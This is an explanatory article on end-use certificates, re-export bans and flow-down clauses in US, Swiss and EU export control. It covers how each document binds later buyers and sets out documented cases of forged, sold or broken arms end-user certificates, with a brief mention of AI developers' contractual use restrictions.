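# End-use certificates and re-export clauses in export control: how reliable they are, and what they imply for use restrictions passed down with AI models

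## What is an end-use assurance, and what does it promise?

An end-use assurance is any written promise about who will use an exported item, for what purpose, and whether the recipient may pass it on. Such assurances are used in export control, the laws by which a government decides which goods, software and technology may leave its territory, and who may receive them. These laws cover weapons and also dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, sensors and advanced computer chips. For many of these, an exporter needs a license. The licensing authority has to decide before shipment, but the conduct it worries about takes place afterwards and abroad, so it asks for an assurance.

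The signer is usually an early buyer. Goods are often resold, and each sale puts another company between the signer and the place where the item ends up. Much of export control therefore depends on what a signed promise proves about conduct several sales later. This also matters to AI developers, some of whom restrict by contract what customers may do with a model and require them to impose the same terms on their own customers.

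### One export, from application to delivery

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer in Ohio wants to sell a precision milling machine, which needs a license, to a distributor in Singapore whose customer there is a factory that makes pump housings. The licensing authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports, and its rules define a role for each party. The manufacturer is the exporter and the applicant. The distributor is the purchaser, because it has contracted to buy the machine, and in this case also the ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad who receives the goods. The freight company that carries the crate is an intermediate consignee, an agent who takes possession only to deliver the goods. The factory is the end user.

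The first document to be signed, before the application, is an end-use statement, which BIS calls a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. Except for exports to China, which have a separate form, BIS routinely requires the statement only for certain major military equipment. Under the current rule, *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal regulations), BIS may request one in other cases at its discretion. If it does so here, the distributor must have the statement signed by a "responsible official", someone with personal knowledge of the facts, authority to bind the company, and power over what happens to the goods. That official may not delegate signing to an employee or agent whose own position carries no such authority.

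The distributor chooses from a short list of options in wording prescribed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It can use the machine in its own manufacturing, build it into another product, resell it unaltered in a named country, re-export it (send it on from the country that first received it) to named countries, or describe some other use. This distributor chooses resale in Singapore. The manufacturer then signs the last block to certify that nobody altered the form after the distributor signed it, and files the application. BIS may first have an official visit the distributor or the factory, which is called a pre-license check. If BIS is satisfied, it grants the license, the freight company ships the machine, and the distributor receives and resells it.

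The factory has not signed anything, because the form has signature blocks for the consignee, the purchaser and the exporter but none for a separate end user. Unless BIS or the manufacturer asks for more, the only written statement of what the factory will do comes from the distributor that sells to it. The distributor may word that statement to cover every application the manufacturer files within four years of the signature, so it can outlast the sale.

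### Four documents

If the goods had been rifles for an army, the army or its ministry would have signed an end-user certificate bearing an official stamp. *Study on the Development of a Framework for Improving End-Use and End-User* (Wood and Danssaert, 2011), commissioned by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, compared the documents that arms-exporting states require and found their terminology inconsistent. Several European and North American states use the title "end-user certificate" on forms for both governments and companies, while other states use half a dozen more names for nearly the same thing. It helps to distinguish four documents.

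| Document | Who signs or stamps it | When | What it attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user certificate (mainly weapons) | The final recipient, often a government; for a private buyer, its government should add a stamp | Before the export license | The arms are for the recipient's own lawful use, and it will not pass them on without the exporting state's written consent |
| End-use statement (mainly dual-use items) | The buyer or consignee, usually a company | Before the export license | The buyer will use or resell the goods only as described |
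| International import certificate | The importer signs; its government stamps | Before the export license | The importing government knows of the purchase and does not object; any re-export will need permission |
| Delivery verification certificate | The importing country's customs service, at the importer's request | After arrival | The goods entered the country |

The import certificate is weaker than an end-user certificate in one respect, even though government backing makes it look like the strongest of the four. The importer, who need not be the end user, gives the undertaking, and under most versions has only to seek permission from its own government before sending the goods elsewhere. Wood and Danssaert note that this leaves the re-export decision with the importing state, and the original exporting state may have no chance to look into the next recipient. The American version is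 somewhat stricter about the initial shipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*, an importer who does not know whether the goods will ever enter the United States can still have a certificate, but BIS stamps it with a triangle to warn the exporting government, and the importer needs written approval before sending the goods to most other countries.

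A delivery verification certificate confirms that goods reached the importer. For goods entering the United States, customs officers certify delivery on a Bureau of Industry and Security form only once the importer has the goods. The importer then sends the form to the foreign exporter, whose government may have made the license conditional on getting it. The certificate does not cover what happens to the goods after delivery.

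### Where the papers came from

Arms buyers were already giving written assurances during the Spanish Civil War, when European governments had agreed not to supply either side. In November 1936 Juan Serrat, who represented the Nationalist rebels in Warsaw, complained to a Polish official that Polish arms were reaching the Republic. Molina Franco (2025) recounts the meeting from Serrat's dispatch in *Polonia, las armas y el “affaire” del Sylvia*. The official showed Serrat a note from the Mexican government, which said it would buy war material in Poland, named the diplomat who would handle the purchases, and promised that the material would in no case go to Spain. Serrat replied that the rebels had captured a ship, the *Sylvia*, with Polish papers on board. The official still saw no way to prevent shipments to Mexico and other countries.

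Serrat concluded that Poland would let an arms ship sail as long as its documents did not name Spain. Most of what the Polish state arms exporter sold to middlemen in those years ended up in Spain. On this account, the Mexican note helped the seller whether or not it was true, because it made the export lawful on paper and the Polish government showed little interest in checking it.

Two years later, someone used a forged order for the same purpose in Canada, where customs had cleared 40 bombers for Turkey that went to Barcelona, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Bombers for Spain* (1938). A Canadian minister cited in the Evening Star's *Traced to Spain* (1938) put the number at 34 and maintained that the papers had been in order when the aircraft left. They probably looked in order, since the forgery came to light only because the Turkish ambassador in Washington asked why nobody had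 told him about the purchase, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Aeroplanes for Spain* (1939).

From 1950, Western states ran a joint embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc through a committee known as COCOM. They dealt with this weakness by having the exporting government hear from the importing government before and after a sale. A declassified paper in the CIA's files describes this pairing of import certificate and delivery verification as the first of the group's "ancillary controls", adopted early in 1951. The paper adds that the exporting country still had to take care that the exporter and final recipient were reliable, and to carry out end-use checks where necessary, especially when the recipient was in a non-participating country with busy transshipment areas.

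For certificates from countries outside COCOM, much depended on being able to tell a real signature from a forged one. According to another declassified paper held by the CIA, only five named officials could certify Yugoslav end-use certificates, and the COCOM secretariat kept facsimiles of their signatures and sample certificates in the three languages the Yugoslavs used.

Parts of this system survive. Singapore has run its scheme since 1955, and Singapore Customs' *Import and Export of Goods Covered under Import Certificate and Delivery Verification* still describes it as an assurance to the exporting country that sensitive goods are meant for a specific end user in Singapore. The United States partly withdrew in 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Support Document Requirements for License Applications* stopped requiring import certificates and delivery verification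 from U.S. license applicants and cut back the end-use statement. American importers can still obtain both certificates when a foreign government asks for them.

### The three promises, and when anyone can check them

Whatever the format, the signer makes up to three promises: who the user is, what the use will be, and that the item will not be transferred to anyone else without permission. UNODA's *Small arms*, a page from the UN disarmament office, lists closely matching purposes for end-use certificates. Not all exporting states ask for all three promises. Wood and Danssaert found a re-export clause throughout their sample, but Australia, Hungary, Italy and Singapore asked for no assurance about use.

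A licensing authority can check the identity of the user before anything ships. Wood and Danssaert divide this check into authentication and verification. Embassies and consulates usually handle authentication, which establishes that the signature and seal are genuine and that the signer held the office stated. To verify the content, officials find out whether the company exists and functions, whether it has a record of illicit dealing, and whether the order makes sense for it. They can do much of this from a desk, using business directories, the internet and diplomatic contacts. The statement itself is poor evidence of the user's identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns applicants that a name, address and line of business preprinted on a letterhead do not prove who signed or where the goods will end up. Even a genuine certificate from a genuine body may come from an undeclared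 agent buying for somebody else.

Officials can only partly check the promise about use in advance. They can ask whether the item suits the stated purpose, and whether the recipient has the technical ability to use it and the means to store it safely. A factory that makes pump housings obviously needs a milling machine, for example, but officials can't check beforehand whether it will use the machine to make them. The signer can truthfully state only a present intention, and the American rules treat the promise that way. The signer certifies the facts "to the best of our knowledge" and must send the exporter a new statement if facts or intentions change, though often only the signer would know that they had.

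No one can check the promise against onward transfer before shipment, because the conduct has not happened yet. Officials can estimate the risk from the recipient's record and the strength of export controls in its country. Evidence comes later, from a delivery verification certificate or from a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit the recipient and look for the goods. (Post-shipment verifications and pre-license checks are together called end-use checks.) The certificate and the visit each show where the goods were on a particular date. An inspector who finds the milling machine bolted to the factory floor in March learns very little about where it will be in October. The promise also has no natural end, since an army or a company may want to sell its equipment as surplus many years later.

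In 2011 most exporting states did not collect even dated evidence of delivery. Wood and Danssaert examined the certificates of 20 states in detail, and five (Finland, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland) required some form of delivery verification. Belgian law required it too, but the Flemish authority had dropped it for lack of resources. In Wallonia and Brussels, the certificates usually came back about a year and a half after the export, following many reminders, although the legal deadline was three months. Some customs officers the researchers interviewed had never seen or heard of such a certificate. These figures are old, cover only arms, and describe what states wrote into their forms, not necessarily what they did. Still, the pattern fits the difficulty of checking, with the most paperwork for the promise that officials can check from a desk and the least for the one that requires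 an inspection on site.

### Later buyers

If the third promise is broken, or the first was false from the start, the result is diversion, which means that an item goes to a user, place or use that the licensing authority did not approve. Diversion can happen in transit, soon after delivery, or long afterwards, as when a corrupt officer sells weapons from a state arsenal. A common route is transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country on the way to another. Transshipment is lawful in itself and usually done for ordinary commercial reasons, such as the lack of a direct service or a cargo too small to fill a ship. But it creates more places where goods can change hands or be given new papers. Free trade zones, where traders store and rework goods without paying duty, add to the risk. Wood and Danssaert cite a UN inquiry in which only half of the 132 respondents recorded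 goods entering or leaving such zones.

A flow-down clause is the usual way, on paper, to extend a restriction to later buyers. It is a contract term that obliges a buyer to impose the same restriction on its own customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on import certificates contain a requirement of this kind. An importer who wants to resell to another American buyer must first get that buyer to accept all the importer's obligations in writing and promise to attach the same conditions to every later sale or transfer. The importer keeps these papers on file and remains responsible for delivery. If the foreign exporter wants delivery verification, each seller also gives the next buyer the certificate number and asks them to pass it on.

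The same rules let an importer who has resold the goods keep the customer's name from the foreign supplier. The importer can send the customs-stamped form to BIS instead of the supplier, and BIS issues a notice that the goods arrived. The supplier and its government then have proof of delivery but not the name of the company that has the goods. The certificate's promises last only until the goods are delivered into the importing country's economy. After that, ordinary American export control law governs any re-export.

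## How does a ban on re-export bind buyers further down the chain?

A promise normally binds only the person who makes it, so when the Singapore distributor signs an end-use statement for a milling machine, the statement does not bind the factory that later buys the machine. Governments reach later buyers in three ways. The United States applies its own law to the goods wherever they are. Arms-exporting states obtain a promise from the buyer's government. Since 2024, the European Union has required its exporters to write a ban on re-export to Russia into certain sales contracts.

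### American law outside America

American export control continues to apply after goods leave the United States. As Göcke (2026) explains in *The Increasing Extraterritoriality of EU Sanctions Law*, the BIS rules depend on an item's origin as well as on the act of exporting it. They cover everything located in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American components make up more than a set share of the value, which is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed ones. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can cover goods with no American content if the maker used certain American technology, or a plant built on it, and the goods are going to certain countries or recipients. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need an American license.

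These rules apply to later buyers whether or not they have promised anything. If the distributor sells the milling machine to a dealer in another country, the machine stays under US jurisdiction, even if nobody tells the dealer, and it stays there when the dealer resells it. Many resales need no license, since the requirement depends on the item, the destination and the user. But if a resale needs one, a company that sells without it breaks US law, even if it has never dealt with an American firm.

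A foreign dealer may well not know this, so BIS makes the exporter print a warning, the destination control statement, on the commercial invoice. *Destination control statement and other information furnished to consignees* (BIS, 2024) prescribes the wording. The warning states that the US government controls the items and has authorized them only for the country and user named, and that the recipient may not pass them on, alone or built into something else, without US approval or another authorization under US law. The requirement applies to physical shipments of anything on the Commerce Control List, the BIS list of controlled goods, except travelers' baggage and gifts. For some goods, including the most advanced computing chips, the invoice must also show the item's classification number, which a later buyer can use to look up the license requirements.

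The U.S. Commerce Department's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, the 2016 rule that harmonized the wording, says the statement is meant to alert foreign recipients that American rules apply and prohibit diversion. It gives notice of obligations that exist anyway. It probably matters most as evidence, because criminal liability requires a willful violation, and a company with the warning in its files will find it hard to plead ignorance. But the wording is stricter than the law, since "authorized" includes shipments that need no license, and a recipient who reads only the invoice cannot tell which resales are lawful. The duty to print the warning also falls on the exporter at the time of export, and the rule does not require the distributor to copy it onto its own invoice, so the dealer may never see it.

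The U.S. State Department's arms rules go further on this point. *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the exporter, "U.S. or foreign", to put the warning on the invoice for licensed re-exports and retransfers as well as for the first shipment. The invoice must also give the end user, the country of ultimate destination and the license number.

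The same rules set out how a holder gets permission to pass a weapon on:

1. Before the first export, the applicant determines the specific end user, end use and destination, and the license covers only those.
2. For significant military equipment, the foreign consignee, the foreign end user and the applicant all sign a nontransfer and use certificate, Form DSP-83. The State Department issues no license until it has the form.
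3. A holder who later wants to resell the weapon, send it elsewhere or change its use applies to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The application identifies the original license, the items and their value, and the new user, use and destination, and it includes all the papers that a new export license would need.
4. The holder may go ahead only with written approval, unless an exemption applies.

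A foreign manufacturer that builds American components into a weapon of its own design generally needs consent to export the weapon. Under one exemption, it may send the weapon to a NATO government, or to the governments of five other allies, without asking first, but it must notify the Directorate within 30 days. The exemption excludes significant military equipment, missile technology and very large contracts.

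According to the Federal Register's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2006), the State Department added language that year to make clear that the section on violations covers re-export or retransfer from one foreign destination to another. A violation can therefore occur in a deal where both the seller and the buyer are foreign.

Sometimes an American company licenses a foreign one to build a weapon instead of exporting it. The State Department then imposes restrictions through the contract between them. The agreement cannot take effect without the department's approval, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional clauses required only in manufacturing license agreements* (2024) prescribes much of the text. The foreign licensee may not transfer the technical data, or anything it makes from the data, to another foreign person without authorization. It may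 sell only to governments in the agreed territory and to private companies buying under contract with those governments. One party must report all sales to the State Department each year by quantity, type, value and recipient.

The licensee also agrees to include the destination control statement in a contract, invoice or similar document whenever it sells or transfers what it has made. This flow-down clause is stronger than a private one because a customer who ignores the statement may be violating US law as well as the terms of sale. The clauses that refer to the US government stay in force after the agreement ends.

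The difficulty is enforcement. American authorities can fine or prosecute a foreign reseller, or put it on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign companies and other parties that face special license requirements. These measures work well against a firm that has American customers, needs American parts or has managers who travel, but they are much weaker against a small trading company that has none of these and can close after one deal.

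### A promise from the buyer's government

An exporting state can instead put the burden on another government, which has police, customs officers and courts. Under the American arms rules, when the end user is private, the State Department may require the government of the destination country to sign the DSP-83 too. In Switzerland, a declaration from the recipient state was for many years the main safeguard against onward transfer. Journal21's *Verunglücktes Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (2026), a commentary by an opponent of the recent reform, says the old law required the Swiss government to demand a non-re-export declaration whenever it allowed an arms export.

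Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested these declarations. Several European governments asked to send Ukraine Swiss-made arms, some of them bought years earlier. The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, replied that the War Materiel Act did not permit it. The best-known request was Germany's, for ammunition for the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft vehicle. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland also turned down Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, and that Robert Habeck, then Germany's vice chancellor, said he could not understand the decision. Germany nevertheless did not send the ammunition.

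Germany kept its promise although it badly wanted to be released from it. But conditions were unusually favorable. The German state had made the promise itself and still had the goods, so no later buyer was involved. A delivery to Ukraine would also have been hard to hide. And Germany exports arms itself, so if Patrick Walder of Amnesty International is right, in remarks cited by Journal21, that every European state demands such declarations, breaking the promise would have damaged a safeguard on which Germany relies. The case shows that a government may keep its word after openly asking for permission and being refused. It is much weaker evidence about a corrupt officer or a private dealer, who would not ask.

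Germany and other customers responded to the refusals by saying they could hardly go on buying Swiss arms under these terms. Journal21 notes that Swiss arms exports have nevertheless reached record levels and that Germany is among the best customers. A supporter of reform, quoted by Revill in a Reuters report on the parliamentary vote, therefore exaggerated in claiming that neighboring countries no longer bought from Switzerland at all. But the fear of losing orders was enough to change the law.

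On November 29, 2026, Swiss voters approved the change with 54.3% in favor. *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (Xinhua, 2026), which draws on the government's account, reports that buying states will no longer always need Swiss consent to re-export. The Federal Council will demand a declaration when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires one. It may also approve exports to any of 36 mostly Western partner states if the exports are compatible with neutrality and with Swiss foreign and security interests. *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026) reports that this applies even if the partner is involved in an armed conflict.

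The reform leaves open the question that led to it. Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal. Journal21 reports that the Swiss People's Party, the SVP, supported the bill only on condition that Ukraine got no Swiss weapons through resale either, and that the other center-right parties gave in. Reuters' *Swiss close in on relaxing restrictions on arms exports* (2025) describes the government's new discretion as a way to reduce the risk of indirectly supplying countries at war. Germany might therefore still have to give a declaration when it buys ammunition in the future, but only if the Federal Council chooses to ask for one. *Die Schweiz lockert Regeln für Rüstungsexport* (Bernet, 2026) notes that it is still open how the Council will use this discretion. The Council also decides when the new rules take effect, and until then the old ones apply.

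Even the old rules had a large exception for components. Thomson Reuters explains that Switzerland generally asks for no declaration from buyers in a list of favored countries on parts and assemblies worth less than half of the finished product. The Swiss Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026) extends that list, from July 1, to every member of the EU and of EFTA, a small free trade association to which Switzerland belongs. Unlike the American arms rules, the Swiss rules therefore usually stop applying to such a part once a manufacturer in a listed country has built it into a weapon.

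### A private contract, on government orders

The European Union has long rejected the American approach. It holds that a state may regulate conduct on its territory and by its own nationals, but that regulating foreign companies' conduct abroad violates international law. In 1996 it forbade its companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. After 2022, European goods reached Russia through countries that had imposed no sanctions, and under its own doctrine the EU could not simply prohibit traders in those countries from reselling them.

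But it could regulate the European company that sold the machine. Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the main EU regulation on trade with Russia, obliges exporters to "contractually prohibit" re-export to Russia or for use in Russia. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted it in December 2023. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), a set of official answers to exporters' questions, gives the scope:

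| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Goods | Aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and ammunition, and common high priority items |
| Buyers | In any non-EU country except partner countries, which in mid-2024 were the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Iceland |
| New contracts (from December 19, 2023) | Must contain the clause as of March 20, 2024 |
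| Older contracts | Had a transition period until December 19, 2024 |
| Exempt since June 2024 | Contracts with foreign public authorities and international organizations, though the exporter must report them |

Common high priority items are the 50 types of goods, such as integrated circuits, that Western governments most want to keep from Russia's weapons industry. The partner countries are exempt because they have similar export bans. Arnold & Porter's *EU Sanctions* (2024), a law firm's advisory, points out that some goods that the EU bans may face no equivalent restriction in a partner country, and suggests using the clause there as well.

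The contract must also provide "adequate remedies" for a breach. The Commission says these should be strong enough to deter the buyer, and gives terminating the contract and charging a penalty as examples. An exporter that learns of a breach must inform its national authority. If a buyer refuses the clause, the exporter should not sell to it.

An exporter can bind its direct buyer by contract, but the buyer's customers are harder to reach, because a contract creates duties only for those who agree to it. An English case from 1915 involved something very close to a flow-down clause. Dunlop sold tires to a wholesaler, Dew, which agreed to keep to Dunlop's list prices and to get the same promise from the traders it supplied. The department store Selfridge promised Dew that it would keep to those prices and pay Dunlop £5 for every tire it sold below them, but then sold below list price. Dunlop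 sued Selfridge and lost in the House of Lords, because Dunlop's contract was with Dew and it had given Selfridge nothing in exchange for the promise. Laws in England and elsewhere now let outsiders enforce some promises made for their benefit, but these laws do not impose a duty on someone who never agreed to one.

An exporter's restriction binds a later buyer only if every seller in between passes it on. Even then, each buyer has usually made its promise to the company that sold to it. If the buyer breaks that promise, the seller may have lost nothing and may not want to sue a good customer.

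The Commission's template for the clause is meant to make up for this by giving the direct buyer further duties. The buyer must not send the goods to Russia, directly or indirectly. It must also use its best efforts to ensure that nobody further down the commercial chain defeats the purpose of the ban, and set up an adequate system to detect such conduct, including by resellers. It has to report problems at once and answer the exporter's requests for information on compliance within two weeks. Failure in any of the first three duties is a material breach, which allows the exporter to end the contract and claim a penalty. The penalty is a percentage, agreed by the parties, of the contract value or the price of the goods, whichever is higher.

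Göcke treats the best-efforts duty as mandatory and compares Article 12g to the American re-export rules, since both are meant to cover every later movement of the goods. The comparison fits the article's purpose better than its wording. According to *Guidance published on "No Re-Export to Russia" clauses*, a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, the article mentions breaches only by the exporter's direct counterparty, and the Commission's template clause is stricter than the law. Exporters may use other wording, and an exporter that includes only the legal minimum has a promise from its distributor but no assurance about later buyers.

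Clifford Chance also doubts that every court would enforce the penalty if it bears no relation to the exporter's loss. This is a serious weakness, because an exporter whose machine turns up in Russia has typically been paid in full and would have little to claim without a fixed penalty. The exporter faces a stronger threat than the buyer, since leaving out the clause is a criminal offense in most EU states.

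Before Article 12g existed, the Commission had recommended something closer to a flow-down clause. In April 2022 it advised companies to have their foreign buyers promise to resell the goods only to parties that also commit to keeping them out of Russia and Belarus. Article 12g, adopted in 2023, does not require this, but later EU provisions do for narrower purposes. Since December 26, 2024, under Article 12ga, a company that licenses trade secrets or other intellectual property for common high priority items must oblige its foreign partner to prohibit sublicensees from using that intellectual property for Russia. According to Covington's *EU adopts additional sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (2026), EU sellers of oil tankers must now take measures against resale to Russia, notably a contractual ban on onward transfer that the purchaser has to repeat in any later sale. The EU may have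 been willing to require more for tankers because they are easier to follow through several owners than a crate of integrated circuits.

The EU has public measures for later buyers too, but they are separate from the contract. It can freeze the assets of a foreign company that helps others circumvent the sanctions, or cut it off from European dual-use goods. It can also ban exports of particular goods to a whole country that persistently fails to stop their onward sale, and in April 2026 it did so for the first time, with two categories of goods for Kyrgyzstan. Göcke objects that the contract clause delegates to private companies a task that belongs to the member states, and calls the arrangement a "trick" to avoid the appearance of extraterritorial law. The objection has force, since a company can be expected to enforce a clause against its own customer only reluctantly. (Whether Article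 12g has reduced the flow of goods to Russia is a question for the trade data, taken up later.)

### What the seller must find out

Sellers cannot always rely on the signed paper, because "reason to know" can be enough for liability under American law. The law treats a seller as knowing something if the seller was aware of a high probability that it was true, and officials may infer that awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

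BIS guidance describes red flags, which are circumstances suggesting that goods are headed for the wrong user, use or destination. For example, a customer may be reluctant to discuss what the product is for, order something that doesn't suit its business, turn down installation and training that buyers of such a machine normally want, or give a freight forwarder as the final destination. Without a red flag or a specific legal requirement, an exporter may generally accept what the customer tells it. If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire, and if it cannot resolve its doubts, it should hold back from the transaction or take the matter to BIS. The guidance also warns companies not to discourage customers from volunteering awkward information.

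The baseline for weapons is stricter. Even when there is no red flag, the State Department expects exporters to determine the specific end user, end use and destination before they apply, and to review all readily available information from public sources and the other parties to the deal.

EU law has moved in the same direction. Since December 26, 2024, Article 12gb has required exporters of common high priority items and some other sensitive goods to non-partner countries to assess the risk that the goods will end up in Russia, and to have policies and controls to manage that risk. They must also ensure that foreign subsidiaries they control do the same when selling such goods. Exporters therefore have to look at the actual trade, whereas they can comply with Article 12g by adding a paragraph to a contract. A small exporter may still struggle to find out where its goods go after they reach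 its distributor, whose customer list is often a commercial secret.

The United Kingdom deals with this ignorance differently. Its sanctions end-use controls, in force since May 13, 2026, apply when the government informs an exporter that particular goods risk being diverted to a sanctioned destination or to someone connected with it. The risk may lie in the goods, the route, an intermediary or the end user. The exporter then needs a license, and exporting without one is a crime. As Covington explains, an exporter that has received no such notice may export as usual under these controls.

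The British approach makes sense where officials have intelligence that a company could not obtain, and it spares exporters from guessing. But it stops only the shipments the government has already identified as suspicious. The government would probably not issue a notice about a new trading company with no record, though a salesperson might see that the company has no workshop.

### One machine, four companies

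Suppose the manufacturer sells its milling machine to the Singapore distributor, which sells it to a reseller in a country with no sanctions on Russia. The reseller sells it to a local company, the final buyer, which sends it by truck to an arms plant in Russia. Because the machine is numerically controlled, it is a common high priority item. For the first mechanism, assume the manufacturer is American, and for the third, German. For the second, assume the exporting state obtained a declaration from Singapore that the machine would not leave without consent, although governments seldom exchange promises over a single machine tool.

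| | Distributor | Reseller | Final buyer | Who can act against the final buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American law | Signed an end-use statement and received the invoice warning; may not send the machine to Russia without a license | Promised nothing and may have seen no warning; same license requirement | Same position as the reseller | US authorities, by fine, prosecution or the Entity List |
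| Promise between governments | Must follow Singapore's export law; Singapore, not the distributor, made the promise | Promised nothing | Promised nothing | Nobody, on the strength of the promise |
| Contract under Article 12g | Promised the manufacturer not to re-export to Russia; with the template, also to monitor later buyers | Has a contractual duty only if the distributor wrote one in, normally owed to the distributor | Has a contractual duty only if the reseller wrote one in, normally owed to the reseller | The reseller, if its contract has the clause |

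Only the American version gives a government a legal claim against the final buyer for what it did with this machine. To act on that claim, BIS has to learn of the sale and identify the company, which may be difficult if the manufacturer's records end in Singapore. A fine has little effect unless the company has assets that the United States can seize, and prosecutors need to find its managers in a country willing to extradite them.

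In the second version, the exporting government would take its complaint to Singapore. If the distributor had shipped the machine without permission, Singapore could punish it under Singaporean law, and would have a reason to, because other exporting states would judge Singapore's next declaration by how it responded. The reseller's government would have promised nothing and might see nothing wrong. This problem did not arise with the Gepard ammunition, because the ammunition stayed with the state that had signed.

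If the distributor knowingly sold the machine for Russia, the German manufacturer must report the breach and can end their contract and claim the penalty. If the distributor was honest, the outcome depends on the clause's wording. Under the template, the manufacturer could argue that the distributor's monitoring was inadequate, but under a minimal clause the distributor has probably done nothing wrong, and the manufacturer has no claim against anyone. The EU could still put the final buyer on a sanctions list, regardless of the contracts.

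The versions can overlap. A German machine with enough controlled American components falls under the BIS rules as well as Article 12g, so the final buyer could need an American license to send it to Russia even if no seller passed on the European clause.

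## How do end-user certificates turn out false, and what does the law do about it?

When a licensing authority decides on an arms export, it usually has an end-user certificate from abroad. That certificate may be forged, or a corrupt official may have sold it. The government that signed it may never have intended to keep the weapons, or may have changed its mind later and given them away. It may also keep its word but lose the weapons to thieves or an enemy. Each of these has happened in at least one documented case, and checking that the certificate is genuine would expose only some of them.

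### Five cases

In July 2006, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained a copy of a forged certificate, purportedly from Burkina Faso, for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the forger had worked from a genuine certificate with the same date and reference number. (It is a joint study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute; Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones; and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.) The broker named on the forgery had close links to a Hungarian firm without a brokering license and to a defunct company in the Seychelles. That company's supposed director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer whose identity someone had apparently stolen. Burkina Faso confirmed the fraud, but the experts did not identify the real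 buyer.

Much cruder forgeries have worked. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, reports in its 2008 review *Who's Buying?* that weapons went to Croatia after a Polish official approved their sale on a certificate from the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen", a state that had ceased to exist two years earlier.

A trafficker can buy a real form instead of forging one. In 2003 a corrupt official supplied a certificate on the letterhead of Rwanda's defense ministry. An authorized representative had signed it and left the date, contract number, supplier and description of the weapons blank. It cost about $200, according to an observer cited by the Small Arms Survey, and a similar form from Chad cost $2,000. The buyer fills in the blanks once he has a deal, and can copy the form for further deals. The Survey takes the Rwandan example from a story of what it calls "pseudo-illicit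 trafficking", so it is evidence that such a form was for sale, but not that anyone shipped weapons with it.

The next certificate was genuine and properly signed. On December 12, 2015, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the US Army, which had certified that the United States would be the end user. Iraqi police recovered the missile's tube from Islamic State forces in Ramadi 59 days later. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) documents the case and reports that a Syrian rebel group later published photographs of its fighters with a missile from the same lot. The United States had acknowledged supporting the Syrian opposition, mainly through Jordan and Turkey, but did not answer the investigators' questions about the missile. Nobody has shown what the official who signed the certificate intended, but the missile reached Islamic State forces so quickly that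 the US Army probably never planned to keep it.

Switzerland's case is more ambiguous. In 2003 it exported over 225,000 hand grenades to a Middle Eastern country that had signed a declaration against re-export. The next year the recipient donated some of them to another state in the region for counter-terrorism operations, and the second state lost them. Domit and colleagues report that investigators documented a Swiss grenade of this type in Aleppo Governorate, Syria, in 2021. The Swiss authorities regarded the donation as diversion because nobody had told them about it. But their form did not clearly define "re-export" or say whether it included gifts and loans, so the first recipient may have signed sincerely, thinking a donation was allowed. In 2012 Switzerland added wording that rules out transfers without payment and began to require a senior official's signature.

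In the last case, the buyer may have done nothing wrong. Bulgaria exported a machine gun to Iraq's defense ministry in April 2005. Islamic State forces overran the Mosul region in mid-2014 and moved captured Iraqi arms to their siege of the Syrian town of Kobane. Conflict Armament Research found the gun there in February 2015, shortly after the siege. The certificate was probably true when the ministry signed it, and the ministry had the gun, or at least the right to it, for nine years.

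### What a phone call can establish

Authenticating a certificate can be as simple as calling the government named on it. The table shows what the caller would hear in each case and what else could have raised suspicion before export. It separates sold certificates into two kinds because the Small Arms Survey found that a few officials, for a much higher fee, also agree to vouch for the certificate if anyone asks.

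| What is wrong | What the caller hears | Other warning signs before export |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody forged the certificate | "We did not issue this" | Missing seal, reused reference number, unknown broker |
| An official sold it and offers no further help | The official does not defend it | Blank or vague entries, a simple letterhead |
| An official sold it and will vouch for it | "It is genuine" | A different answer from another office; an order that does not suit the country's forces |
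| The signatory plans to pass the weapons on | "It is genuine" | Weapons that the signatory's own forces do not use |
| The signatory will change its mind | "It is genuine" | A record of broken promises |
| The holder will lose the weapons | "It is genuine" | Poorly guarded depots, a war nearby |

A call therefore exposes forgeries and the cheaper kind of sold certificate, and is well worth the little effort it takes. For the other four problems, the exporting state has to judge the buyer.

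That judgment can be awkward when the buyer is an ally. The US government treats it as a warning sign when a country orders weapons its forces are not known to have. The missile that reached Ramadi and the rockets the US Army was then buying from Bulgaria and Romania were Soviet types. The army was known to buy such arms for partner forces, so officials in both countries had reason to ask who would actually use them.

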